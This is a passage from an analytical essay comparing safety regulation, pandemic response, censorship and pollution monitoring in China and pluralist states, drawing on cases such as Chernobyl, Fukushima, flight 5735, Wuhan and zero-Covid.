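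The CAAC's record is much worse on Chinese accidents. On 21 March 2022 China Eastern flight 5735, an older model of Boeing 737, dived from cruising altitude into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. A month later the CAAC published a summary reporting no problems with the aircraft's maintenance, the crew's qualifications or the weather. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials believed, from the flight data, that someone in the cockpit had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

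International rules call for a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise an update on each anniversary. China has not published a final report. The CAAC issued short updates in 2023 and 2024 that gave no cause, and it issued none in 2025. It also rejected a citizen's request for information in 2025, saying disclosure could harm national security and social stability.

Foreign scrutiny did not lead to a published report in this case. American investigators took part because Boeing had built the aircraft, but the country where a crash happens controls the official report. The CAAC may well have learned the cause and told its airlines, but without a published report, other countries cannot learn from the crash and outsiders cannot judge whether the airline or the regulator missed warning signs.

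Americans got much more information after a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, published a preliminary report within six weeks and held three days of public hearings that summer. The board found in the FAA's own records more than 15,000 cases since 2021 in which helicopters and airliners came too close to each other near the airport. Like the Upper Big Branch mine inspectors, the FAA had the information before the accident and did not use it well enough.

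### Nuclear power in three countries

Chernobyl shows how badly a centralized state can regulate even an industry that its leaders care about. The reactors there could become unstable at low power, and the control rods meant to shut them down could briefly increase the reaction instead. Soviet specialists had seen signs of these flaws in an accident near Leningrad in 1975 and in tests in Lithuania in 1983, but they did not properly warn the operators of the other reactors. On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button at the end of a test, and the reactor exploded.

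The authorities did not evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant, until the next afternoon. They announced the accident only on 28 April, after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. The Soviet government first blamed the operators. In 1992 experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, revised their earlier account and put much more weight on the reactor's design and weak Soviet regulation.

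Japan had elections, courts and a free press, but its nuclear regulator was not independent of the industry either. It belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2000 an inspector who had worked for a contractor reported that the power company TEPCO had falsified inspection records. The ministry gave the inspector's name to TEPCO and took two years to make the matter public.

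In 2008 TEPCO's own calculations showed that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach its Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences were designed for waves of less than 6 metres. TEPCO did not build a higher wall. It gave the regulator these results on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the companies had captured their regulator.

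Japan created a new nuclear regulator outside the economy ministry in 2012. In 2024 the regulator refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because an active fault might lie underneath it. The courts were less severe, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives.

China's nuclear regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, is part of the environment ministry. Its regional offices answer to it rather than to the provinces, and it keeps inspectors at the plants. Only a few state companies may run reactors, so the regulator can know each operator well. Within five days of the Fukushima accident, the State Council stopped approving new reactors and ordered inspections of every plant, including those under construction. It resumed approvals in 2012, but only for coastal sites. The pause came just after China had sharply raised its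 expansion targets, and the country later missed its target for 2020. The regulator's staff grew from about 300 to around 1,000.

China's nuclear industry also depended on foreign technology and outside safety reviews. In a history of nuclear safety in China, Toke, Chen and colleagues argue that Chinese leaders and Western firms had a shared interest in building the newest reactor designs there. The IAEA reviewed the Chinese regulator in 2010 and 2016. In 2020, the energy specialist Philip Andrews-Speed described Chinese agencies in Party-led ministries working alongside IAEA inspectors. However, the IAEA's treaty inspections check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agency reviews safety by invitation and cannot force a government to follow its advice.

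*New Kid on the Grid*, an article in a George Washington University journal, is more sceptical. It notes that the IAEA called China's nuclear regulator independent in 2010, but argues that no other Chinese regulatory agency has shown real independence. The nuclear industry has also had corruption. In 2010 a court sentenced Kang Rixin, the former head of one of the main nuclear companies, to life in prison for taking bribes.

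A 2021 leak at the Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong shows why foreign partners matter. In June CNN reported that Framatome, the French company that helped build the plant, had written to the American government about a possible radiation threat. The Chinese regulator then confirmed that about five fuel rods had damaged cladding, but denied raising the limit for radiation outside the plant. In July the French part-owner said it would have shut down a reactor in that condition in France, and a week later the plant closed the reactor for repairs. The leak was small, but the public learned of it through a foreign company's letter, much as New Zealand's government had forced disclosure of the melamine scandal.

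No Chinese power reactor has had a serious accident, but this is weaker evidence than the airlines' record. Five power reactors have had major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island in the United States, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), which makes one meltdown for every 4,000. China's reactors have run for roughly 700. At the world's average rate, the chance of no meltdown in that time is

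e^(−700/4,000) ≈ 84 percent.

An average regulator would therefore probably have a clean record too. The better evidence that China's regulator is competent is that, after Fukushima, it slowed an industry the leadership wanted to expand.

### What the safe industries have in common

The table compares the industries on six conditions that could explain the difference. The ratings are rough judgments based on the cases above.

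| Industry | Few operators | National prestige | Expert regulator | Regulator separate from the industry | Outside scrutiny | Accidents hard to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, China | No, about 210,000 firms | Low | Often not | No, local governments protect firms | Weak | Explosions yes, hazards no |
| Chemicals, United States | No | Low | Too few inspectors | Mostly | Strong, usually after accidents | Explosions yes, hazards no |
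| Airlines, China | Yes | High | Yes | Yes, since 2002 | Strong from abroad | Yes, but the cause can stay secret |
| Boeing 737 MAX, United States | One manufacturer | High | Many experts worked for Boeing | Only partly | Strong after the crashes | Yes |
| Nuclear power, Soviet Union | Yes | High | Experts worked for the industry | No | Almost none | Only the largest |
| Nuclear power, Japan before 2011 | Yes | High | Weak | No | Weak before the accident | Yes |
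| Nuclear power, China | Yes | High | Yes, and growing | From provinces, but not from the Party | From abroad, by invitation | Only the largest |

Having few operators helps. China's nuclear regulator can station inspectors at every plant, which no government could do for 210,000 firms that make or sell dangerous chemicals. But the Soviet Union and Japan had few nuclear operators too, and that did not prevent Chernobyl or Fukushima. A small number of companies can also form close relationships with the regulator more easily.

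National prestige is equally unreliable. It gives leaders a reason to spend money on safety and punish powerful companies, as China did with Air China, but also a reason to hide failures, as the Soviet government did. Prestige seems to improve safety when foreigners can see the results. A Chinese airline may lose foreign passengers and routes after a crash, while the Soviet government expected nobody abroad to learn about the accident near Leningrad.

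Expert staff, a regulator separate from the industry and outside scrutiny better distinguish the safer industries from the rest. Expertise alone was not enough in the Soviet Union or at Boeing, where the people who understood the danger worked for the organisation that had created it. In West, Texas, outside scrutiny alone did not save the firefighters, because nobody with the power to act had been paying attention to the plant.

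Most of these conditions do not depend on regime type. The number of operators and the visibility of accidents depend mostly on the technology. In the United States, as in China, airlines and nuclear plants are much safer than the chemical industry. Any government with enough money can hire experts and move inspectors out of local control. China did both in aviation, while Japan separated its nuclear regulator from the economy ministry only after a disaster.

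Outside scrutiny depends on regime type more than the other factors do. A centralized state can accept foreign inspectors where it wants to buy technology, sell exports or fly abroad, but it decides which industries they see. Few of them visit China's domestic chemical plants. Pluralist states also let journalists, courts and independent investigators examine unglamorous industries, although often after people have died. Whether a state publishes the cause of an accident also depends largely on regime type, as flight 5735 shows.

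Seven cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, particularly since several of the conditions usually occur together. Imported technology could instead explain China's better record in aviation, because China bought aircraft that were already very safe, while local companies designed and ran many of its chemical plants. But China was already flying Western-built jets when it had its crashes in the 1990s and in 2002. Both the aircraft and China's supervision of its airlines improved over those years.

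## Did centralized states handle the pandemic better?

In the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had to notice and admit the danger, slow the virus, and lift restrictions once vaccines made that safer. China did the first and last of these badly, but it was very good at slowing the virus. Among pluralist states, recorded deaths in the first two years ranged from about one per 100,000 people in New Zealand to about 250 in the United States.

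### The alarm China built after SARS

China had hidden a coronavirus outbreak before. SARS, a severe pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong province in late 2002, and the government took more than two months to report it to the World Health Organization (WHO). Provinces needed the health ministry's permission to announce an epidemic, according to *Beyond pilotitis*, and the law did not require local governments to report atypical pneumonia, as doctors were calling the disease. In April 2003 a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told foreign journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the ministry admitted. The leadership soon dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor and mobilised the whole health system, and the outbreak ended that summer. SARS had infected 8,096 people worldwide and killed 774.

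In 2004 China launched an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national disease control centre, so that local officials could not withhold bad news. It cost 730 million yuan, and by 2014 it covered 98 percent of health facilities at county level and above, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. Doctors could also report "pneumonia of unknown cause", a category meant to detect a new virus before it was identified.

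Doctors rarely used that category, even before 2019. They normally needed an expert committee's approval to report a case. When a new bird flu appeared in 2013, the authorities dropped this requirement and received 1,118 reports in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. The reports strained the laboratories, and the authorities brought the committees back (*Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*). The weakness was therefore partly a lack of capacity, since a more sensitive system would have needed many more people to check false alarms.

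Officials were still confident. In July 2019 more than 8,200 of them took part in a drill simulating the arrival of a feverish traveller from abroad. Gao Fu, the head of the disease control centre, said the same year that viruses like SARS could emerge at any time but that there would never be another SARS incident.

### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

On 24 December 2019, Wuhan Central Hospital sent fluid from a patient's lungs to a private laboratory in Guangzhou. On 27 December the laboratory called to say it had found a new coronavirus. The same day, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another Wuhan hospital, reported three members of one family with the same pneumonia, which suggested that the disease spread between people. By 30 December the city's disease control offices had counted 25 cases, but nobody had entered any of them in the national system.

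That day the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices, and someone leaked each one online within minutes. Ai Fen, who ran the hospital's emergency department, circled the word "SARS" on a laboratory report and sent a picture of it to colleagues. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the hospital, passed it on to former classmates. The laboratory had mistaken the new virus for the closely related SARS virus, but the warning was justified. The political scientist Dali Yang (2026) writes in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* that Gao learned of the outbreak from social media. The WHO's headquarters learned of it from a machine translation of a Chinese news article.

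Beijing sent experts on 31 December, and Wuhan announced 27 cases. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a day-by-day chronology for the US Congress, records what followed. On 1 January Wuhan's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and state television repeated the warning nationwide. The next day a hospital official rebuked Ai and told her not to discuss the cases even with her husband. On 3 January police made Li sign a reprimand for a "false statement". He caught the virus and died on 7 February, aged 33. The police later withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family.

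Officials also kept the count low. From 3 January the city counted only patients who had visited a seafood market linked to the first cases, or had been in close contact with such a patient. According to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald, a district official told one hospital to report cases only after superiors approved. The city published no updates during a political meeting from 6 to 10 January. It then cut its total from 59 cases to 41 and kept it there until 16 January, through most of a second meeting. On 11 January a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the virus's genome before the government did. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day for "rectification", though it is unclear whether the publication was the reason.

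On 18 January a Wuhan neighbourhood of 40,000 households held its annual banquet. Two days later Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS, confirmed on national television that the virus spread between people. On 23 January the government closed the city.

Local officials took most of the blame, and the Party removed the party secretaries of Wuhan and Hubei province in February. Wuhan's mayor said in a television interview that the infectious disease law had stopped him from releasing information without permission from above. His explanation was self-serving, but the law did allow only the national health authorities, and provinces they had authorised, to make announcements. National officials had also been in Wuhan since 31 December. According to documents that the Associated Press obtained, the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials on 14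 January that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS, but the public received no comparable warning for six more days.

Yang argues that China was technically well prepared but that the political hierarchy kept it from using what it had. He also blames a mistake that any government could make. Experts underrated the signs of human transmission because they were so sure that people were catching the virus from animals at the market. Researchers later estimated that acting a week earlier would have cut China's infections by two-thirds, and three weeks earlier by 95 percent. These figures come from models, and a virus that people could spread without symptoms might have escaped anyway.

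The WHO's member states asked for an outside review, co-chaired by Helen Clark, who as New Zealand's prime minister had alerted Beijing to the melamine scandal in 2008. In *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response praised the Wuhan doctors who had raised the alarm. It concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one. In its interim report, the panel said that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. The panel did not set out to assign blame, and Zhong was one of its members, so its mild tone towards China is weak evidence that Beijing did little wrong.

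China was still withholding information about the virus's origin in June 2025, when the WHO (2025) published a report on the question by 27 independent experts. They judged that the evidence favoured a jump from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but they could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety at the city's laboratories.

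Officials in pluralist states also hindered warnings. In Seattle, the infectious disease expert Helen Chu wanted to test thousands of nasal swabs from a flu study for the new virus. According to the *New York Times*, federal and state officials would not approve it, partly because her laboratory lacked the right certificate. Her team tested the swabs anyway in late February and found a teenager who had caught the virus locally. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the US disease control agency, told Americans to expect severe disruption. President Trump was furious, and she soon stopped appearing at briefings. But nobody could delete the two women's statements, and neither had to sign a confession.

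### Stopping the virus

Once Beijing decided to act, it moved faster than almost anyone expected. Builders put up a hospital in Wuhan in about ten days, and the authorities kept the city locked down for 76 days. By autumn 2020, most Chinese people were living fairly normally, while Europe was entering its second wave.

China reported 4,636 Covid-19 deaths on the mainland by the end of 2021. Knutsen and Kolvani cite estimates that the true toll in the first months was up to three times the official one. Even if the true toll for the whole period was three times the official count, China would have lost only about one person per 100,000. The table compares China with five pluralist governments, using rounded official figures.

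| Place | Early steps in 2020 | Covid-19 deaths to end of 2021 | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Closed Wuhan, 23 January | 4,636 | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | National lockdown, 25 March | 51 | 1 |
| Taiwan | Checked flights from Wuhan, from 31 December 2019 | 850 | 4 |
| South Korea | Approved first commercial test, 4 February | 5,600 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | National lockdown, 23 March | 148,000 | 220 |
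| United States | First statewide stay-at-home order, 19 March | 820,000 | 250 |

Taiwan never ordered a national lockdown in 2020. It linked its health insurance and immigration records so that doctors could see who had recently travelled, and it rationed masks. After MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its laws so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency and investigators could trace patients through phone and bank card records. During the pandemic, officials published patients' movements in such detail that privacy complaints forced them to cut back. New Zealand went into lockdown with about 200 known cases and no deaths. Its High Court later ruled that the order to stay at home was justified but had no legal basis for its first nine days. The ruling came after the lockdown had ended and did not weaken the response.

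Some pluralist governments ran their pandemic responses from the centre. The Independent Panel studied 28 countries and found that most of those that contained the virus aggressively, including China, New Zealand, South Korea and Vietnam, had one coordinated national command. The successful countries also acted before the evidence was conclusive, and several had learned from earlier epidemics. Island borders helped New Zealand and Taiwan but did not guarantee success, since Britain, also an island, failed to contain the virus.

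Britain's failures are unusually well documented. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in July 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It had planned for influenza, and more for coping with deaths than for preventing them. The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, called the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late". It described February 2020 as a lost month, as the Independent Panel had for the whole world. According to modelling the inquiry accepted, locking down on 16 March, a week earlier than the government did, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Earlier and milder measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary. The inquiry also described a toxic and chaotic culture in Downing Street, and found that ministers repeated the mistake of delaying that autumn.

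The US disease control agency sent out faulty test kits in February 2020, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. Governors then set most of the restrictions, so neighbouring states often had opposite policies. The president told the journalist Bob Woodward in March that he liked to play the danger down. Dividing power among the states made a strong national response harder, but a president who wanted one could have done far more.

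Containment of the pandemic is the best evidence for central command among the industries and emergencies considered so far. China contained a highly contagious virus among 1.4 billion people for almost three years, and no large pluralist state came close to doing the same. But the smaller democracies got similar results without government control of the press or the courts.

### Why zero-Covid lasted so long

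China's policy of stopping every outbreak, known as zero-Covid, relied on mass testing, strict quarantine and sudden local lockdowns. The Omicron variant, which reached China in early 2022, spread much more easily and made the policy far more expensive. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months under lockdown that spring, and many struggled to get food or medical care.

New Zealand had also aimed for zero infections. In October 2021, after the Delta variant got past its controls, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced that the country would give up the goal and rely on vaccines. By mid-December, 90 percent of people aged 12 and over had received two doses. The country reopened its borders in stages during 2022.

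China had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, but it started with working-age adults and never caught up among the old. In March 2022 only about half of people over 80 had received two doses. By late November the share was 66 percent, and 40 percent had received a booster. Many old people feared side effects, and with almost no virus around they saw little need for a vaccine. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that two doses of China's CoronaVac cut deaths among people over 80 by 55 percent. A third dose gave much better protection. The government never authorised the more effective foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens.

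China's leaders had plenty of warning. In Hong Kong, where most people over 80 were unvaccinated, Omicron killed about 9,000 people in early 2022, mostly within a few weeks. In May, Chinese epidemiologists published a model projecting about 1.55 million deaths if the mainland dropped its restrictions, and they described ways to reopen more safely. The government was able to lock down Shanghai, so it could presumably have sent nurses to vaccinate everyone over 80 at home.

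The policy had become hard to question because it was closely identified with Xi Jinping, whom state media credited with personally directing it. In May 2022, five months before the Party Congress that gave Xi a third term, the Party's top leaders ordered officials to fight anyone who distorted, doubted or denied the policy. That month the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called zero-Covid unsustainable, and censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. Yang notes that even the revision of the infectious disease law, which Xi himself had requested in 2020, stalled during these years. The leadership was busy, and the policy's legitimacy depended on celebrating success rather than examining what had gone wrong in Wuhan.

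Local officials had strong reasons to be too strict, because they could lose their posts over an outbreak, much as they could over too many mining deaths, but rarely over an excessive lockdown. The wish to avoid trouble had led officials to hide an outbreak in 2020, and it later led them to seal off whole districts. In January 2022 a hospital in Xi'an turned away a pregnant woman because her negative test had expired a few hours earlier, and she lost the baby.

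In November 2022 the Chinese government began to loosen its rules, but infections were already rising quickly. On 24 November a fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, where residents had been under restrictions for more than three months. Many people blamed lockdown barriers for delaying the rescue, and protests spread to cities across the country. On 7 December the government dropped nearly all of its restrictions. Winter was starting, too few old people were vaccinated, and pharmacies were short of fever medicine. The protests probably hastened the decision, though Omicron might soon have forced it anyway.

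### How many people died at the end?

In the first month after China reopened, its government reported fewer than 40 COVID deaths. It counted only people who had died of pneumonia or respiratory failure caused by the virus, and left out most of those who also had other illnesses. After the WHO criticised this count, the government announced about 60,000 deaths in hospitals up to 12 January 2023, and later about 81,000 up to 30 January. Neither figure includes people who died at home.

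China published no national death register for the period, so researchers had to look for substitutes. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, began with the obituaries that three universities in Beijing and Harbin publish for all their staff, including pensioners. In the two Beijing universities, deaths in December 2022 were five times the expected number. They then looked at how often people in each province searched the internet for words such as "crematorium". In the two reference regions, Beijing and Heilongjiang, searches and deaths had risen and fallen almost exactly together. For every other province they assumed that

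increase in deaths = increase in searches × (reference increase in deaths ÷ reference increase in searches).

Suppose deaths in the reference region rose by 200 percent while searches rose by 100 percent. In a province where searches rose by 50 percent, deaths would have risen by 100 percent. If that province normally had 50,000 deaths in two months, it would have had 50,000 more.

The method gave an estimate of 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December 2022 and January 2023, with an uncertainty range of 0.71 million to 4.43 million. The range is wide partly because the estimate is based on only 203 obituaries. University staff were older and better off than most Chinese people, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

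Fung and colleagues found four national estimates in peer-reviewed journals, ranging from 0.71 million to 1.87 million, and rated all four as having a high risk of bias. The strongest evidence comes from one unnamed Shanghai district, where researchers with access to the death register counted 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, 174 percent more than the roughly 7,650 they would have expected. Xiao and colleagues had estimated a 176 percent rise for the whole of Shanghai. The close match makes their figures more believable, though it may be partly luck because the periods and age groups differ. The district's 13,300 extra deaths alone equal about a sixth of the official toll for all of China.

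China's true death toll was therefore probably at least nine times the official one, and perhaps more than twenty times. That is between 50 and 130 deaths per 100,000 people. By early 2023, the official totals for the whole pandemic were above 300 per 100,000 in the United States and Britain, and between about 50 and 80 in New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. China's death rate was thus far lower than those of the worst-performing pluralist states, and similar to or somewhat higher than those of the best.

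Huang, Li and Yin (2023), in *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also used internet searches and produced the lowest of the four estimates. They calculated that about 1.48 million fewer people than usual died during zero-Covid, leaving a net saving of some 767,000 lives after the final wave. They concede that the figures may be imprecise. Compared with ordinary years, zero-Covid may well have saved lives on balance. But the government could have kept most of that benefit and avoided many of that winter's deaths by vaccinating the old first.

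### Learning from the mistakes

China has since corrected some of the faults exposed by the Wuhan outbreak. It created a national disease control administration in 2021. The revised infectious disease law, in force since September 2025, allows the strictest measures against a disease whose cause is still unknown. A separate law on health emergencies followed in November 2025. It protects people who report in good faith and bans officials from concealing or delaying reports. Since February 2026 the government has offered rewards to the first people to report a major outbreak. Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled the Wuhan outbreak, but warns that officials may still suffer for passing bad news upward. The new laws keep disease control under the Party's leadership, and local officials still have reason to worry about their careers.

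No independent body in China has investigated the first weeks in Wuhan or the decision to reopen in December 2022. In Britain, the Cabinet Office went to court in 2023 to avoid giving the Covid-19 Inquiry Boris Johnson's unedited WhatsApp messages, and lost. The inquiry has been expensive, and it published its findings on the first lockdown more than five years later. The government had already locked down too late a second time, in the autumn of 2020. But later governments cannot easily deny the mistake, and voters removed the governing party in 2024, although the pandemic was only one of many reasons.

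## Can a state that censors still find out what is going wrong?

When officials in Wuhan silenced doctors, they also slowed the news reaching Beijing. Every government that censors runs this risk. Rulers cannot count on local officials to report dangerous factories. A free press would tell the rulers, but it would also tell everyone else how many places have the same problem and who let it happen.

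### Why some autocrats tolerate reporters

In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin model a dictator who needs bureaucrats to work hard but cannot see whether they do. Free media would reveal it, so the dictator could reward good officials and punish bad ones. But free media would also show citizens how well the dictator governs, which makes a revolt more likely. A government that lives on oil income loses little when its bureaucrats perform badly and has more to lose if it falls, so it censors the press and relies on secret police to watch its officials. In data that follow countries over time, media freedom fell as oil wealth grew, especially in undemocratic countries.

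China imports most of its oil and needs capable local officials, so on this theory it should tolerate more reporting than an oil state. But in 2007 Freedom House ranked China 181st of 195 countries for press freedom, below Saudi Arabia, so oil explains only part of the variation in press freedom.

The political scientist Peter Lorentzen explains in *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) why a government might let reporters expose local officials and then stop them partway. In a simplified version of his reasoning, a country has 100 cities. Something goes badly wrong in 10 of them in a calm year, 30 in an uneasy year, and 60 in a bad year, and each kind of year is equally likely. People know about their own city and learn about the others only from the news. Those in cities where something has gone wrong are angry, and they will revolt if they expect more than 55 cities to be angry.

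| Kind of year | Angry cities | Stories published, limit of 30 | Stories published, limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Uneasy | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Bad | 60 | 30 | 40 |

Without censorship, people would revolt in every bad year. If censors stop the coverage after 30 stories, uneasy and bad years look the same. People in an angry city will think a bad year twice as likely as an uneasy one, because trouble like theirs is twice as common in bad years. They therefore expect

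(1/3 × 30) + (2/3 × 60) = 50 angry cities,

and stay at home. A limit of 40 would not work, because 40 stories could only mean a bad year. The government does best with a limit of 30.

Local officials still risk being exposed and punished under that limit. Suppose a corrupt mayor always ends up angering the city's residents. Reporters will expose the mayor every time in calm and uneasy years and half the time in bad ones, which is five times out of six overall. A penalty of 1.2 million yuan is then just enough to deter a bribe of 1 million. Under total censorship no penalty would work, since the government would not know whom to punish.

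The limit also keeps information from the government itself, and leaves it with the least complete information when the most is going wrong. In a bad year, 30 cities with angry residents never make the news, and the leaders cannot tell which ones they are.

### What Chinese reporters could expose

For roughly two decades the Chinese press behaved much as the model predicts. In 1994 state television launched *Focus*, a prime-time programme that investigated corrupt local officials. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* revealed that whole villages in Henan had caught HIV by selling blood, and in 2007 a television journalist exposed brick kilns in Shanxi where as many as a thousand people had been enslaved. Reporters knew they could investigate low-level officials and solvable problems, but not the Party's leadership. The Central Propaganda Department often let them cover a scandal for a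 while and then told them to stop. One editor told Lorentzen that the longer coverage lasts, the more likely reporters are to move from the facts to the causes.

Another explanation is that brave journalists were faster than the censors. Lorentzen doubts this because the department could dismiss editors without giving a reason, so a technical loophole would not have protected anyone. But his interviews cannot rule it out, and both explanations may be partly true.

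Research on social media fits the idea that censors care most about preventing revolt. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before the censors could remove them. The censors often left up criticism of the government but deleted posts that might bring people together to act.

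The model treats the government as one actor, but local officials censor too. Provincial propaganda departments have tried to hide bad news that could hurt their own officials' careers, which is the news Beijing most needs. Companies also press the state to suppress negative reports, and people have been arrested for reporting bad economic news, according to *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020). Editors can also bury a story without deleting it. Widmer (2023) studied more than a million articles from 53 Chinese news outlets between 2020 and 2022 and found that front pages favoured the government's preferred content. An article that cited the state news agency Xinhua was about eight percentage points more likely to appear on the front page.

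The room for critical reporting has shrunk since Xi Jinping took power in 2012. Lorentzen's model suggests one possible reason, which is that a government that cannot fully control the internet may compensate by controlling the press more tightly. Official figures have also become scarcer. The work safety regulator stopped publishing provinces' accidental deaths after 2012, although, as Fisman and Wang note, the death ceilings remained in force. Some investigative reporting continues, such as the 2024 story about cooking oil carried in fuel tankers, but Beijing can rely on it less than it could in 2007.

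### Instruments that report straight to Beijing

Beijing's main substitute has been to collect measurements that local officials cannot edit. It started with air pollution, partly because foreign readings had embarrassed it. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly readings of fine particles, which were typically worse than the official figures.

At that time city environmental bureaus collected air data and sent them to the ministry, which did not check them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014 the government connected the stations to a national network, which sent readings to Beijing in real time and published them every hour. An alarm went off when readings from neighbouring stations didn't match. The instruments for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, stayed the same, so any sudden change in the readings had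 to come from the air or from the people reporting the data.

Greenstone, He and colleagues used this change to measure the earlier cheating in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). They studied 654 stations in 123 cities, comparing readings from just before and just after the day each city automated. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the later average, and stayed high. Satellite measurements did not jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. They found clear underreporting in 33 of the 74 cities they could test separately, and it was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose sharply after automation. This suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little, although the government was also publicising air pollution more at the time, which could explain some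 of the rise.

Automation did not stop the manipulation, because cities still maintained the stations. Officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton into them. So in 2016 the ministry handed the stations to six private companies. It chose the companies itself, paid them directly and gave each one cities in several provinces, so that none would grow close to a local government.

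Cities found a way around this too. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined the other contracts that local environmental bureaus gave these companies, such as building extra stations in industrial zones. In 2015, a city typically had a 12.5 percent chance of signing such a contract with one of the companies in any quarter. After the reform, that chance rose by about 17 percentage points more for the company that ran the city's own monitors than for the other five. This pattern appeared only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. Once a city had signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Local bureaus also punished fewer air polluters within 15 kilometres of a monitoring station, where the largest polluters tended to be.

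Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that these deals cancelled 65 to 130 percent of the reform's benefit in the cities that made them. The estimate is uncertain because cities chose whether to sign, and those that did were more polluted to begin with. Limited regulatory capacity contributed to the failure, since the ministry had hired companies only after concluding that it lacked the staff to run nearly 1,500 stations. It never banned them from selling other services to the cities they monitored, possibly because a ban would have put off bidders.

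Readings from instruments inside factories can also be unreliable. After China tightened its sulphur dioxide standards for coal power plants in July 2014, the plants' own chimney monitors reported a 13.9 percent drop in concentrations. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, found that satellites recorded a decline only about half as large on average. Satellites also pick up pollution from other sources, so cheating may not explain the whole gap, but the plants probably improved by less than they reported.

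### Clean water at the monitoring station

Monitoring can also change what officials do even when nobody fakes the data. China built water monitoring stations on its main rivers in the 1990s, largely for research. In 2003 the government began to count their readings when deciding officials' promotions. A station detects only pollution that flows past it, so a factory just upstream can damage a mayor's career, but one just downstream cannot.

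*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compares polluting factories on either side of water-monitoring stations. Between 2000 and 2007, factories immediately upstream released over 57 percent less organic pollution than those immediately downstream. They were also over 24 percent less productive, because they had spent heavily on pollution-control equipment that did not raise output. The gap appeared only after 2003 and was largest in cities whose leaders had a chance of promotion. Upstream factories paid more in pollution fees, although they polluted less. The gap was also wider at automated stations, which suggests that officials at manual stations had found it easier to change the readings.

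The policy made the water cleaner. Average readings improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, and national industrial emissions fell too. But the cost to factories was high, and people living downstream of a station got less protection than those upstream. Guojun He and colleagues estimate that regulating this kind of pollution from 2000 to 2007 cost more than 800 billion yuan.

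Factories can also evade the monitoring stations by choosing when to discharge waste. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* describes reports of factories releasing waste water during storms. Residents usually noticed the releases from the smell or colour of the water.

The government has responded mostly with more enforcement. A new Ecological and Environmental Code took effect on 15 August 2026 and bans swapping samples, fabricating records and similar practices. A month later the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, called fraud by monitoring agencies a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). The campaign that followed begins by asking the agencies to inspect themselves.

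### Inspection teams and factory closures

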